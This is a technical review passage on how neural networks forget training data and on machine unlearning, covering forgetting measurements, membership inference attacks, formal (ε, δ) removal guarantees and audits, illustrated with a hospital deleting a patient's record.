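How much of a task the model forgets depends on the angle between the directions that the two tasks' inputs cover. At 0 or 90 degrees, it forgets nothing. For a single angle θ, with the data and the true weights scaled to at most 1, forgetting after one pass through both tasks is at most ½ cos²θ (1 − cos²θ), which is largest at 45 degrees. These results assume that both tasks follow the same rule. The new record (1, 0) with label 0 broke that rule, which is why it did so much damage at 0 degrees.

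But a developer can't reliably predict forgetting from similarity alone. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) analyses two tasks in another linear model and finds that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting only when the model has plenty of spare weights. When it has barely enough weights, forgetting no longer peaks at intermediate similarity. The order of training also matters. Evron and colleagues construct sequences of tasks after which the model has forgotten nearly everything, but they also prove that forgetting fades towards zero if the same tasks repeat in a cycle or at random.

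Training only on new data can make a model drop old behaviour even when it has room for both. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a model as a mixture of an old component, with share β, and a new component, with share 1 − β. Both components are already correct, so the ideal model would keep some of each. But standard fine-tuning on new data drives β to zero, because the new data almost never look as if they came from the old component. The model stops using the old component and so loses all of its behaviour, but the component itself stays intact in this setup.

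Palit and colleagues found a similarly indiscriminate effect in the last layer of the simple model they used to explain spurious forgetting. As the model learned new facts, this layer raised the scores of the new answers for every old fact. The increase stopped once the model had learned the new facts, but it never reversed. When they froze the layer during fine-tuning, the recovered accuracy on old facts rose from 0.56 to 0.61, so the layer accounted for only part of the loss.

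### What happens when developers add an aim

Most methods that target particular data use the forget set's gradient. *CUFG* (2025), for instance, recomputes the forget set's average gradient during fine-tuning and corrects the retain set's gradient whenever it points too much towards the forgotten data.

Chen and colleagues calculate how much such a correction must cost. At each step they let the weights move only a short distance and require the forget set's loss to rise by a certain amount. Let q be that amount as a share of the largest rise possible within that distance, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which runs from −1 (opposed) to 1 (aligned). To first order, their results are as follows:

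- If c ≤ −q, an ordinary step on the retain set is enough.
- If c is between −q and √(1 − q²), the step has to include the forget set's gradient, but it can still avoid harming the retain set.
- If c > √(1 − q²), every step that meets the requirement makes the model worse on the retain set.

For q = 0.5, the two thresholds are −0.5 and about 0.87, so the hardest data to delete are those that closely resemble what should stay. However, Chen and colleagues measure success by how much the loss on the forget set rises, not by how close the model comes to a retrained one.

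The damage is also uneven. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that raising the loss on the forget set, or training on random labels for it, does the most damage on similar examples that should stay. They call this localized collateral forgetting. They prove that, in a linear model with one deleted record, raising that record's loss adds an error on each retained record proportional to the square of the dot product between the two inputs. The added error is therefore largest for records that point in a similar direction to the deleted one and almost zero for records at right angles to it.

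They tested this by deleting half of the couch images from CIFAR-100 and measuring accuracy on different groups of images, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 47.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 79.0% | 95.2% | 94.1% |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 94.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 98.6% |
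| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 99.4% |

Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget set, made the model stop recognising a third of the couches it should have kept, though the last column barely shows this damage. The model also still recognised more of the deleted couches than the retrained model did. If the hospital used gradient ascent to delete the woman's record, most of the harm would probably fall on the other patients with her disorder, and an average over all patients would hardly show it.

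Retain-set fine-tuning did not have this problem. It lost slightly less on the retained couches than on the retained images as a whole. It also removed the least, leaving the deleted couches 32 points above the retrained model's level.

Fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards doesn't fully repair the damage from random labels. Dolgova and Stich prove, again for a simple model, that this fine-tuning can restore the right predictions on the retained training examples while leaving errors on new inputs that resemble the deleted data. The hospital could check all 49,999 remaining records and find nothing wrong, yet the model could still make worse predictions for the next patient with the same disorder.

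They trace the damage to the labels. Random labels and reversed gradients push the model towards answers that a retrained model wouldn't give, and the error spreads to whatever resembles the deleted data. The ideal label for a deleted example is the retrained model's own prediction, as with the label 0 in the two-weight model, but getting that prediction requires retraining. Their method, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates it by training a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones and using that network's predictions as the labels. When they trained the small network on randomly chosen retained images instead, the unlearned model's accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, compared with the retrained model's 47.4%, so the method depends heavily on using similar images.

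The method took 227 seconds, while retraining took 1,559. Dolgova and Stich tested it only on image classifiers, and all the deleted images came from one class.

### How much the training settings matter

How much a model forgets also depends heavily on training settings unrelated to the data. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned language models on new tasks while varying the learning rate (the step size η) and the batch size (the number of examples in each step). They measured how much the models lost across nine earlier abilities, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

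In one comparison, two runs used the same examples to train a model to choose and call software tools. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points less on the new task than the other, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting was harder to avoid with questions from the American bar exam, where even the settings with the best balance gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on the old ones.

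The losses were also broad, with most of the nine abilities rising and falling together across settings. A higher learning rate therefore mostly makes the model forget more of everything, which is of little use to someone who wants to delete one record.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, offer a partial explanation. Under some smoothness assumptions, they prove that a single step raises the loss on old tasks by at most

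C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where L is the loss on the current batch of new data and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Forgetting can be large when the model takes big steps on data it finds difficult. On data it already fits, L is close to zero and so is the limit, which agrees with what Ding and colleagues found for retain-set fine-tuning.

Prashant and colleagues used this result to design a schedule called FINCH, which lowers the learning rate when the loss is high. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model the facts about fictitious authors in TOFU. Standard fine-tuning reached 83.5% on the new facts but lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. FINCH reached 83.3% without lowering the average. A small fixed learning rate lowered it by only 1.5 points, but reached only 65.8% on the new facts. Joshi and colleagues had more success with low learning rates, perhaps partly because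 they also used smaller batches, which allow more steps in the same number of epochs.

The bound limits how much a model can forget, but for deletion the woman needs assurance that it has forgotten at least a certain amount. As developers get better at preserving old abilities, ordinary updates will remove even less of her record.

Training settings may also help explain why results for retain-set fine-tuning vary so much. Ding and colleagues' fine-tuned model still recognised nearly twice as much of a removed CIFAR-10 class as Gao and colleagues' did. The hospital could raise the learning rate until its network fails on the woman's record, but the larger steps could also reduce the network's accuracy on the other 49,999 records.

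It would also be hard to tell how far the forgetting had gone. Joshi and colleagues looked for warning signs that don't require testing the old abilities, such as how far the weights had moved and how the loss on the new task changed. None of these noticeably distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that didn't.

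## How fast do networks forget single training examples, and which ones last longest?

Networks can lose most of the measurable trace of a single example within thousands or tens of thousands of further training steps. Repeated and unusual examples usually last longest, and they are also the easiest for attackers to detect. This gradual loss gives some real privacy to a person with an ordinary record in a very large dataset. It gives much less to a patient with a rare blood disorder whose record is in a small hospital dataset.

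### Measuring how an example fades

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) measures forgetting by how well a privacy attack works. It defines a training algorithm as having forgotten an example if, k steps after the algorithm last used it, an attack A succeeds at a rate of at most α. If the attack guesses whether the model was trained on the example, a 50% success rate is no better than chance.

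The researchers trained two models, one on ordinary data and one on the same data plus some planted examples. They then continued training both on the ordinary data alone, running the attack at intervals to see whether it could still tell the two models apart. They planted examples that a model can get right only by memorising them, because an example the model never memorised would count as forgotten immediately.

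For very large datasets, they inserted the planted examples at a single point in training. For smaller ones, they kept the examples in the data for many epochs and then removed them, as the hospital would remove the woman's record.

In speech and language models, the planted examples were canaries, which are artificial strings such as random words. The researchers ranked each planted canary against all the other canaries they could have planted, starting with the one on which the model had the lowest loss. Its exposure is

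exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary).

Suppose there are 1,024 possible canaries. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is 10 − 0 = 10, and an attacker who tries the canaries in rank order finds it on the first guess. At rank 32, its exposure is 10 − 5 = 5. A canary the model has never seen would typically rank near the middle, at about 512, for an exposure of 1. Each point of exposure lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

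### How fast the planted examples faded

Jagielski and colleagues found forgetting in every setting they tried. On ImageNet, they planted images ten times each at epoch 50 and used an attack to identify them. The attack's precision, the share of flagged images that really were planted, took ten epochs (about 50,000 steps) to fall to roughly 65%. The attack was set to flag 10% of the images that were not planted, so at 65% precision it caught about 19% of those that were.

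In an experiment on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, researchers planted each canary 20 times and removed them all after 50,000 steps. Average exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 over the next 10,000 steps, meaning the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2, slightly above the level for canaries the model had never seen.

In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure returned to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 steps. But it had only reached about 2, so the model had little to forget.

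These attacks were strong. On ImageNet, the attacker could compare the final model with a copy saved just before the planted images went in, and a real attacker would rarely have such a copy. But Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attack can't prove a model has forgotten, and they construct cases in which a model never forgets.

### Repeated and unusual examples

Repetition had the clearest effect. With ten copies of each image, the attack's precision on ImageNet took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70%, but with a single copy it was already below 70% at 200 steps after planting.

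Hard examples, which a fully trained model gets badly wrong if it wasn't trained on them, also lasted longer than easy ones. Earlier studies found that attacks work best on duplicates and outliers, so the records most exposed at the start also stay exposed longest. The woman's record is probably one of them. If few other patients have her disorder, the network can fit her record only by learning something specific to it.

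Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in Forgettability Sequence*, appear to find the opposite, that networks first forget the examples most vulnerable to membership inference. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier to forget the 100 most vulnerable images, its accuracy on those images fell from 100% to 49%. When the 100 images were chosen at random, accuracy fell only to 90%.

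The difference comes from the test. Accuracy falls most on unusual images, because the network can't classify them from what it learned from other images. Retrained models showed the same pattern, with 52% accuracy on the exposed images and 82% on the random ones. So the drop in accuracy doesn't show that an attacker could no longer detect the exposed images. In Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, accuracy on the planted images had levelled off after 20,000 steps, as if the network had forgotten them completely, but the attack's precision was still about 70%.

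### Continued training as a deletion method

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, evaluated the hospital's simplest option, retain-set fine-tuning, which they call naive retraining. They used three tests, and each led to a different conclusion.

The first experiment removed a whole class from CIFAR-100. After ten epochs, the network still classified about 40% of that class correctly, whereas a model retrained without it would score zero.

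Graves and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on a set of individual CIFAR-100 images, and the results suggested much faster forgetting. The attack's recall, the share of the removed images that it identified as training data, fell from 0.975 to 0.092 after one epoch, 0.059 after two and zero after three. But recall doesn't account for unseen images that the attack wrongly flags, so an attack that flags every image has a recall of 1. The attack was also an older type that, unlike the one Jagielski and colleagues used, didn't adjust for each example's difficulty. A stronger attack might have succeeded for longer.

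Graves and colleagues used a model inversion attack to try to reconstruct what the network had learned about a class. The attack starts from an image of faint noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the network more confident that the image shows, say, a 3. After ten epochs of training on MNIST handwritten digits without any 3s, the attack still produced somewhat recognisable 3s. The researchers judged the images by eye and picked the best of several attempts, so the result is hard to quantify. It also concerns a whole class rather than a single record.

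Graves and colleagues concluded that naive retraining was too slow and did not protect the data. They also warned that none of their tests measures how much information a network has kept.

### Undoing the updates

Their alternative, amnesiac unlearning, reverses the training steps that used the deleted data. During training, the developer records which examples were in each batch and how much that batch changed the weights. To delete an example, the developer subtracts the changes from every batch that contained it:

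w′ = w − Σ Δ_b,

where w is the trained weights and Δ_b is the change from batch b. Membership recall dropped to zero at once, before any further training.

Subtracting a record's update from the final weights does not produce the model that retraining without the record would, because each update depends on those before it. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway to the label. A record with label 8 moves the weight to 4. The next record has label 4, so the weight stays there. Subtracting the first record's change of 4 returns the weight to 0. Training on the second record alone would have moved it to 2, so the subtraction has also removed what the model would have learned from that record.

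Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they undid up to about 1% of batches, then fell quickly as they undid more. A little fine-tuning restored it. If the hospital trained in batches of 100, each epoch would have 500 batches, and the woman's record would be in one of them, or 0.2%. Removing five patients from different batches would reach 1%. Undoing a batch would also discard what the network learned in that step from the 99 other patients. The hospital would have to store a full set of weight changes for every batch it might later need to undo.

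### Why dataset size matters

Jagielski and colleagues suggest that Graves and colleagues found forgetting too slow because they used small datasets. With batches of 256, an epoch takes about 5,000 steps on ImageNet and about 195 on the hospital's 49,999 remaining records, so ten epochs on those records are fewer than 2,000 steps. The ImageNet attack's precision fell below 70% after 20,000 steps, which would take about 100 epochs on the hospital's records.

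Jagielski and colleagues found that images seen once per epoch for ten epochs were forgotten about as fast as images inserted ten times at once. The hospital's network also saw the woman's record once per epoch, so the ImageNet result for ten copies is the relevant one.

Small datasets also slow forgetting. The network already fits the remaining records, so training on them barely changes the weights. A model training on new text from a huge collection keeps making errors, which lead to larger updates.

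But dataset size doesn't explain everything. Graves and colleagues used a small dataset, yet their membership attack failed after only three epochs. Their conclusion that forgetting is slow therefore rests mainly on accuracy and on images recovered by model inversion, neither of which Jagielski and colleagues used to measure privacy.

### Measurements on larger models

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most precise recent measurements in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, and inserted extra documents into its data. They chose these documents at random, one from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. They then compared the result with the developer's own run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

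For documents that the model saw once, the trace was the average increase in how likely the model found their text, compared with their unseen partners. It decayed as follows:

| Updates since the model saw the document | Share of the peak trace remaining |
|---|---|
| 1,000–2,000 | 68% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 39% |
| 12,000–16,000 | 19% |

The true shares are probably lower, because the researchers could measure the trace only every 1,000 updates and so missed the actual peak.

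By the end of this stage, the trace of a single document was usually too weak to detect. An attack that used the developer's run as a reference, which no real attacker would have for this purpose, caught only 3.8% of the documents in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of those outside it. But the traces add up across documents, and 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time.

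Repetition made single documents much easier to detect. These are the results for scientific papers, at the same 1% rate of false alarms:

| Copies in the training data | Papers detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Some documents were easy to detect after a single exposure. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack detected 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site. Hospital records are often short and formulaic too, so they may resemble these posts more than they resemble scientific papers.

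*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides the best case for relying on forgetting. The researchers trained billion-parameter models from scratch and inserted passages, biographies and test questions during different parts of training, some up to 256 times. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, none of the tests detected them in the final model. When they came only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than one that had seen them throughout. The researchers therefore recommend putting sensitive data early in training, though they note that their tests may miss some of what a model remembers. The order of the data also has to be chosen before training, so this approach can't help a hospital that receives a deletion request afterwards.

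Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, found a similar effect of repetition when they inserted benchmark questions throughout the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Four copies of each question raised the final score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

Very faint traces of training data can last much longer. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested whether language models assign higher probability to text that appeared later in training. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the order of the text in the first epoch was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The correlation was tiny and took 64 million tokens of test text to detect, so it would be of little use against one person.

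### How the learning rate changes forgetting

How long an example's effect lasts also depends on the learning rate when the model trained on it and on the learning rates afterwards. Jagielski and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 60. Images planted just before the cut lasted much longer than those planted just after it, because the model learned them in steps ten times as large as the ones that followed.

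The same effect can hide forgetting in a finished model. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. Documents from the first 4,000 updates left an average peak trace of 0.0843, of which 21% remained at the end. Documents from after update 20,000 left an average peak trace of 0.0217, of which 82% remained, so both groups ended at about 0.018. Someone who tested only the final model would see equal traces and might conclude that it had forgotten nothing.

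*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports a related pattern in four models that process both images and text. When the learning rate fell during training, canaries seen early had higher exposure at the end than those seen late, but the order reversed when the learning rate was constant.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that matches search queries to web pages, offers a way to estimate how long forgetting takes. It adds up the learning rates of all the training steps after a query and its page last appeared. The model had half forgotten a pair when this sum reached about 0.42, and had forgotten it above about 0.56. At a constant learning rate of 0.0001, the sum reaches 0.42 after 4,200 steps, but at 0.00001 it takes 42,000. These thresholds apply to one model and measure whether it still finds the right page, not whether an attacker could detect the pair. Still, they suggest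 that a hospital that uses a low learning rate to protect its network's accuracy will also wait longer for the network to forget the woman's record.

### Why some rare text survives

Some text stays in a model even though it appeared only a few times in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why this happens in Pythia, a family of open language models. It compares the gradients of memorised passages with the updates from other training data. This is similar to using the dot product to predict whether a step on new data will raise the loss on an old example.

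For passages that appeared more than five times, other data tended to push the weights in the opposite direction to the passages' own updates. The model kept forgetting these passages and needed the repetitions to relearn them. For memorised passages that appeared at most five times, updates from other data were on average almost at right angles to the passages' gradients, so they hardly affected the model's memory of them.

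The researchers studied only 32 passages of each kind and chose ones that the final model could still recite. The rare passages in the study were therefore unusual, because most rare text is forgotten. But more training of the same kind would do little to erase a passage like these, so the hospital couldn't assume that a few extra epochs would remove the woman's record.

### Forgotten records that return

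Forgetting can also reverse. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes language models that stopped producing certain email addresses as training went on, then produced some of them again at later checkpoints. This happened when new training data shared short sequences of text with the forgotten addresses.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) may describe another case of spurious forgetting, in which facts that seem lost remain in the weights. After a model learned 20 facts in sequence, 225 of its 327 wrong answers about facts it seemed to have lost contained material from a fact it learned later.

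When Banaei and colleagues put OLMo 2 through the developer's usual final training, their average trace weakened and then partly returned. Fine-tuning on example conversations reduced it to 70% of its earlier level, but the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, brought it back to 90%. After the last stage it was 89%. Individual documents' traces changed considerably in strength along the way, and single documents became somewhat harder to detect overall. A hospital that tested its network after one round of training could therefore find a weaker trace than after the next.

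## What does a guarantee of removal promise, and why does ordinary forgetting give none?

A guarantee of removal limits how well anyone, using any test, can tell from the finished model whether the forget set was in the training data. Ordinary forgetting comes with no such limit. Researchers observe it with particular attacks on particular models, and in theory a model can forget a record quickly, slowly or never, depending on the learning algorithm, the data and what the attacker knows.

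### The formal definitions

Suppose the hospital trains a network on all its records, D, and then runs a procedure to unlearn a forget set, F. Let X be the resulting model, and let Y be a model produced by a reference procedure with access only to the retain set. X and Y are random because training is random.

Exact unlearning takes the retrained model as Y and requires that, for every set M of possible models,

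P(X ∈ M) = P(Y ∈ M).

(ε, δ)-unlearning allows a gap. In the form used by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, it requires

P(X ∈ M) ≤ e^ε P(Y ∈ M) + δ and P(Y ∈ M) ≤ e^ε P(X ∈ M) + δ

for every M, every dataset D and every forget set F. If ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities have to be equal. Retraining from scratch is therefore (0, 0)-unlearning, as Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, point out.

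ε limits the ratio between the probabilities, and δ leaves room for rare outright failures. Suppose a procedure retrains properly 99 times out of 100 and otherwise hands back the original model unchanged. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.01, yet it would ignore one deletion request in a hundred. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller δ.

Researchers differ on which reference model to compare the unlearned model with. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses a model that never trained on the removed record. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) uses a definition by Sekhari and colleagues, in which the reference model is trained without the forget set and then also goes through the unlearning procedure, with an empty deletion request. If the procedure adds noise to the weights, both models have that noise. This guarantee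 still hides whether the forget set was ever in the training data, but it doesn't promise that the unlearned model will be as accurate as an ordinary retrained model.

The formula comes from differential privacy, which limits every record's effect during training. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* notes that a differentially private model already meets the requirement for removing a record, because it never depended much on that record. A model can meet the removal requirement without being differentially private, since it can memorise a record and a later procedure can still remove it.

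### What ε means for an attacker

To apply the definition to a membership inference attack, let M be the set of models for which the attack answers "yes, her record was in the training data". P(X ∈ M) is then the attack's true-positive rate and P(Y ∈ M) its false-positive rate, so

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

With ε = 0.6 and δ = 0, e^ε is about 1.82. An attack that wrongly says yes 1% of the time can rightly say yes at most 1.8% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The same argument applied to the attack's "no" answers gives another limit, which matters when ε is large:

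true positives ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positives − δ).

Taking the lower of the two limits, with δ = 0, gives these maximum true-positive rates:

| ε | At 1% false positives | At 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 27.2% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

A guarantee with ε = 5 therefore permits an almost perfect attack. The guarantee also limits how much an attacker's beliefs can change. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that the woman was a patient by at most e^ε, so if ε = 0.6, an attacker who thought the probability was 50% could raise that estimate to about 65%.

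The guarantee covers only the new model, not what an attacker can learn by comparing it with the old one. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, built an attack that compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning. It sorted TinyImageNet images into forgotten, retained and never seen with 95.6% accuracy when tested on SISA, an exact unlearning method. This doesn't contradict SISA's guarantee, but it means retraining can't protect the woman from someone who saved the hospital's earlier model.

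The guarantee also doesn't protect patients whose data stays in the training set. When Fu and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier without the forget set, an older attack labelled 90.9% of the retained images as training data, up from 80.3% before retraining. Those figures don't show how many unseen images the attack also labelled as training data, so part of the rise could be a general tendency to label images that way.

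### One attack or every attack

The forgetting experiments by Jagielski and colleagues support claims about one attack, one success rate and the models tested. Unlearning requires a claim that holds for every attack, dataset and forget set. The researchers acknowledge this difference and call unlearning the stronger requirement because all possible attacks must fail.

The hospital needs a guarantee that holds for every dataset because it has only one and can't know in advance whether removal would fail on it. The guarantee must also hold for every forget set because the hospital doesn't choose who asks for deletion.

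The precision of the ImageNet attack fell to about 65% after ten epochs. With equal numbers of planted and unplanted images, that means 65 correct accusations for every 35 false ones, a ratio of 1.86, whose natural logarithm is about 0.6. Jagielski and colleagues write that differential privacy with ε ≈ 0.6 would permit this result. But the result doesn't guarantee privacy at that level. It shows only that ε is at least about 0.6, if δ is zero and sampling error is small. A better attack on the same models could show that ε is at least 2, or 20, and no number of failed attacks would set an upper limit.

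### An outlier that k-means never forgets

Jagielski and colleagues also studied forgetting in models simple enough to analyse, and found a case in k-means where one record keeps its influence permanently. The k-means algorithm sorts data into k groups by assigning each point to the nearest group centre, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating these two steps. They set k to 2 but drew data from three clusters, centred on −1, 0.03 and 1, so the algorithm had to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours.

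The initial data, ten points from each outer cluster, put the two centres near −1 and 1 and the boundary between the groups near 0. When 100 new points arrive from each cluster, most of those from the middle cluster fall just right of the boundary. They pull the right-hand centre towards them until its group contains the whole middle cluster.

Adding one outlier at −0.01 to the initial data reverses this. The outlier is slightly closer to the left-hand centre, so it joins that group and moves the centre from −1 to about −0.91. The boundary shifts to about 0.045, so most of the middle cluster now falls to the left of the boundary, and the whole cluster ends up in the left-hand group.

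Anyone who sees the final groups can therefore tell whether the outlier was present. Over 200 trials, the attack was 97% accurate and never marked an absent outlier as present. Adding more data doesn't weaken the effect, because the new points join whichever grouping already exists.

A guarantee for every dataset has to cover cases like this one, even though the researchers built it to make forgetting fail. K-means is not a neural network, but forgetting fails here because the loss has several minima, and the losses of deep networks do too.

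### Forgetting depends on what the attacker doesn't know

Even a model with a single minimum may not forget if the attacker knows enough about its training. Jagielski and colleagues show this with a model that is just an estimate θ of the average of the data. Each step moves the estimate towards one record x:

θ ← θ − 2η(θ − x) = (1 − 2η)θ + 2ηx.

Suppose two runs use the same records in the same order, except for one record. Their estimates differ from the step that uses that record, and each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − 2η. For η between 0 and 0.5, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the gap shrinks but never reaches zero. With η = 0.1, about 0.0014% of it remains after 50 steps. An attacker who knows the other records and their order can repeat both runs and see which one gives exactly the hospital's result.

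The researchers tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. According to their text, an attacker who knew the batch order was still 97% accurate after 95 epochs for logistic regression, but the caption of the matching figure describes a neural network and perfect accuracy after 45 epochs. The attack grew steadily weaker when the attacker didn't know the batch order. Further training hid the example only from people who didn't know the order, and a hospital employee with the training logs might know it.

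Random sampling does cause forgetting when the attacker can't see the samples. Suppose two runs start from the same estimate, and one takes its first step on a record v while the other takes it on −v. Both then take k steps on fresh random draws from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the Rényi divergence of order α between the two final estimates is at most

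(2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Rényi divergence, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and a low value limits every attack. A higher α gives more weight to the outcomes that would expose the record most clearly. If the data average zero and have covariance Σ, vᵀΣ⁻¹v is the squared distance of v from the average, measured in standard deviations. It is 9 for a record three standard deviations out and 100 for a record ten out.

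With α = 2, the bound is 36/k for the closer record and 400/k for the more distant one. It falls to 0.01 after 3,600 steps for the closer record and 40,000 for the other. At that divergence, the best possible attack with a 1% false positive rate would have a true positive rate of about 1.3%.

The bound shrinks only as 1/k because it has to hold for every learning rate below 0.5. At any fixed rate, the exact divergence given in the proof eventually falls by a constant factor per step, which is much faster. These are the numbers of steps needed to bring it down to 0.01:

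| | Record 3 standard deviations out | Record 10 standard deviations out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, η = 0.1 | 17 | 22 |
| Exact, η = 0.0001 | about 2,200 | about 7,100 |
| Bound for every learning rate | 3,600 | 40,000 |

This theorem does limit how well any attack can do. But it assumes Gaussian data, fresh samples at every step and a loss with one minimum, and Jagielski and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the Gaussian assumption holds in practice. The hospital's network has many minima and trains on the same 49,999 records in every epoch, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Koloskova and colleagues write that retain-set fine-tuning may cause some forgetting but doesn't provide (ε, δ)-unlearning. Their own method needs added noise and limits on the size of the weights or gradients.

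### What an audit can show

Mercuri and colleagues define an unlearning algorithm as a way to update the model paired with a certificate that the update works. For retraining, the certificate is the fact that retraining is exact. Retain-set fine-tuning has an update but no certificate, though a developer might hope to get one from thorough testing.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues designed an audit that estimates ε directly. They set aside 4,500 CIFAR-100 images as candidates for deletion. In each run, they added a random half to the training data, then used the unlearning method to remove them. The auditor knew the network's starting weights and the order of the data. It examined the resulting model, picked the 3,000 candidates it could judge most confidently, and guessed which had been in the training data. If enough guesses are right, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε exceeds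 a certain value.

They ran similar audits on a model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on ε:

| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.2 |

The CIFAR-100 result for retain-set fine-tuning rules out any useful guarantee. But it concerns the removal of about 2,250 images at once, so it doesn't show how exposed any single image was.

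Gradient ascent looks almost perfect on Shakespeare but fails badly on CIFAR-100, so a developer who tested it only on Shakespeare could easily conclude, wrongly, that it works in general. The Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the loss to estimate a record's effect, comes with a proof. But the proof assumes a convex loss, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, and the network's loss isn't convex.

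A good score is much harder to interpret. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited model clipping, a noisy form of fine-tuning with a proven guarantee, at settings where the proof gives only ε = 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. The audit nevertheless returned a lower bound of about zero. The method may be far better than its proof, or the audit may be too weak to detect what remains.

Too few runs can also produce a reassuring result. An older kind of audit, which tries to tell pairs of unlearned models apart, returned a lower bound of zero after ten runs even when it made no mistakes, because ten runs were too few to support a higher bound.

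### The same weights from different data

Inspecting the weights can't settle the question either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the same weights can arise from training with or without a given record.

The two-weight model illustrates this. It was trained on a record to delete and a record to keep, which has input (1, 0) and label 3, and its original weights were (3, 2). Suppose the hospital also holds a record with input (0.6, 0.8) and label 3.4. Retraining without the record to delete then gives (3, 2) again, because no other weights fit both remaining records, so the original model is already perfectly unlearned. Without that extra record, retraining gives (3, 0), so the original model is not unlearned.

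In deep networks the match is only approximate. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and this average varies little between large batches. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the variance of the updates from single examples, the chance that a batch's update differs from the average update by at least τ is at most σ²/(bτ²).

With large enough batches, the hospital could therefore find a batch without the woman's record that changes the weights almost exactly as the original batch did. It could substitute such batches in its training log wherever her record appears, leave the network untouched, and claim to have retrained. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They tried random substitutes for batches of 1,000 on a small network for handwritten digits, and matched the original updates to within about 10⁻⁶.

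Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that an owner has to provide evidence of having run it correctly. They also say that forging invalidates all existing approximate methods, but this is too strong for (ε, δ)-unlearning. A forged log shows that the weights could have come from the retain set, whereas the (ε, δ) definition already concerns procedures, because it compares how likely each one is to produce those weights. Elsewhere, they accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but add that someone still has to verify that the owner used the certified algorithm.

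Forged logs may be easier to catch than their experiment suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much a training step normally varies when someone recomputes it. For the same kind of digit network, recomputing the step on the same graphics card changed the result by about 10⁻⁸. Replacing whole batches produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than this at standard precision.

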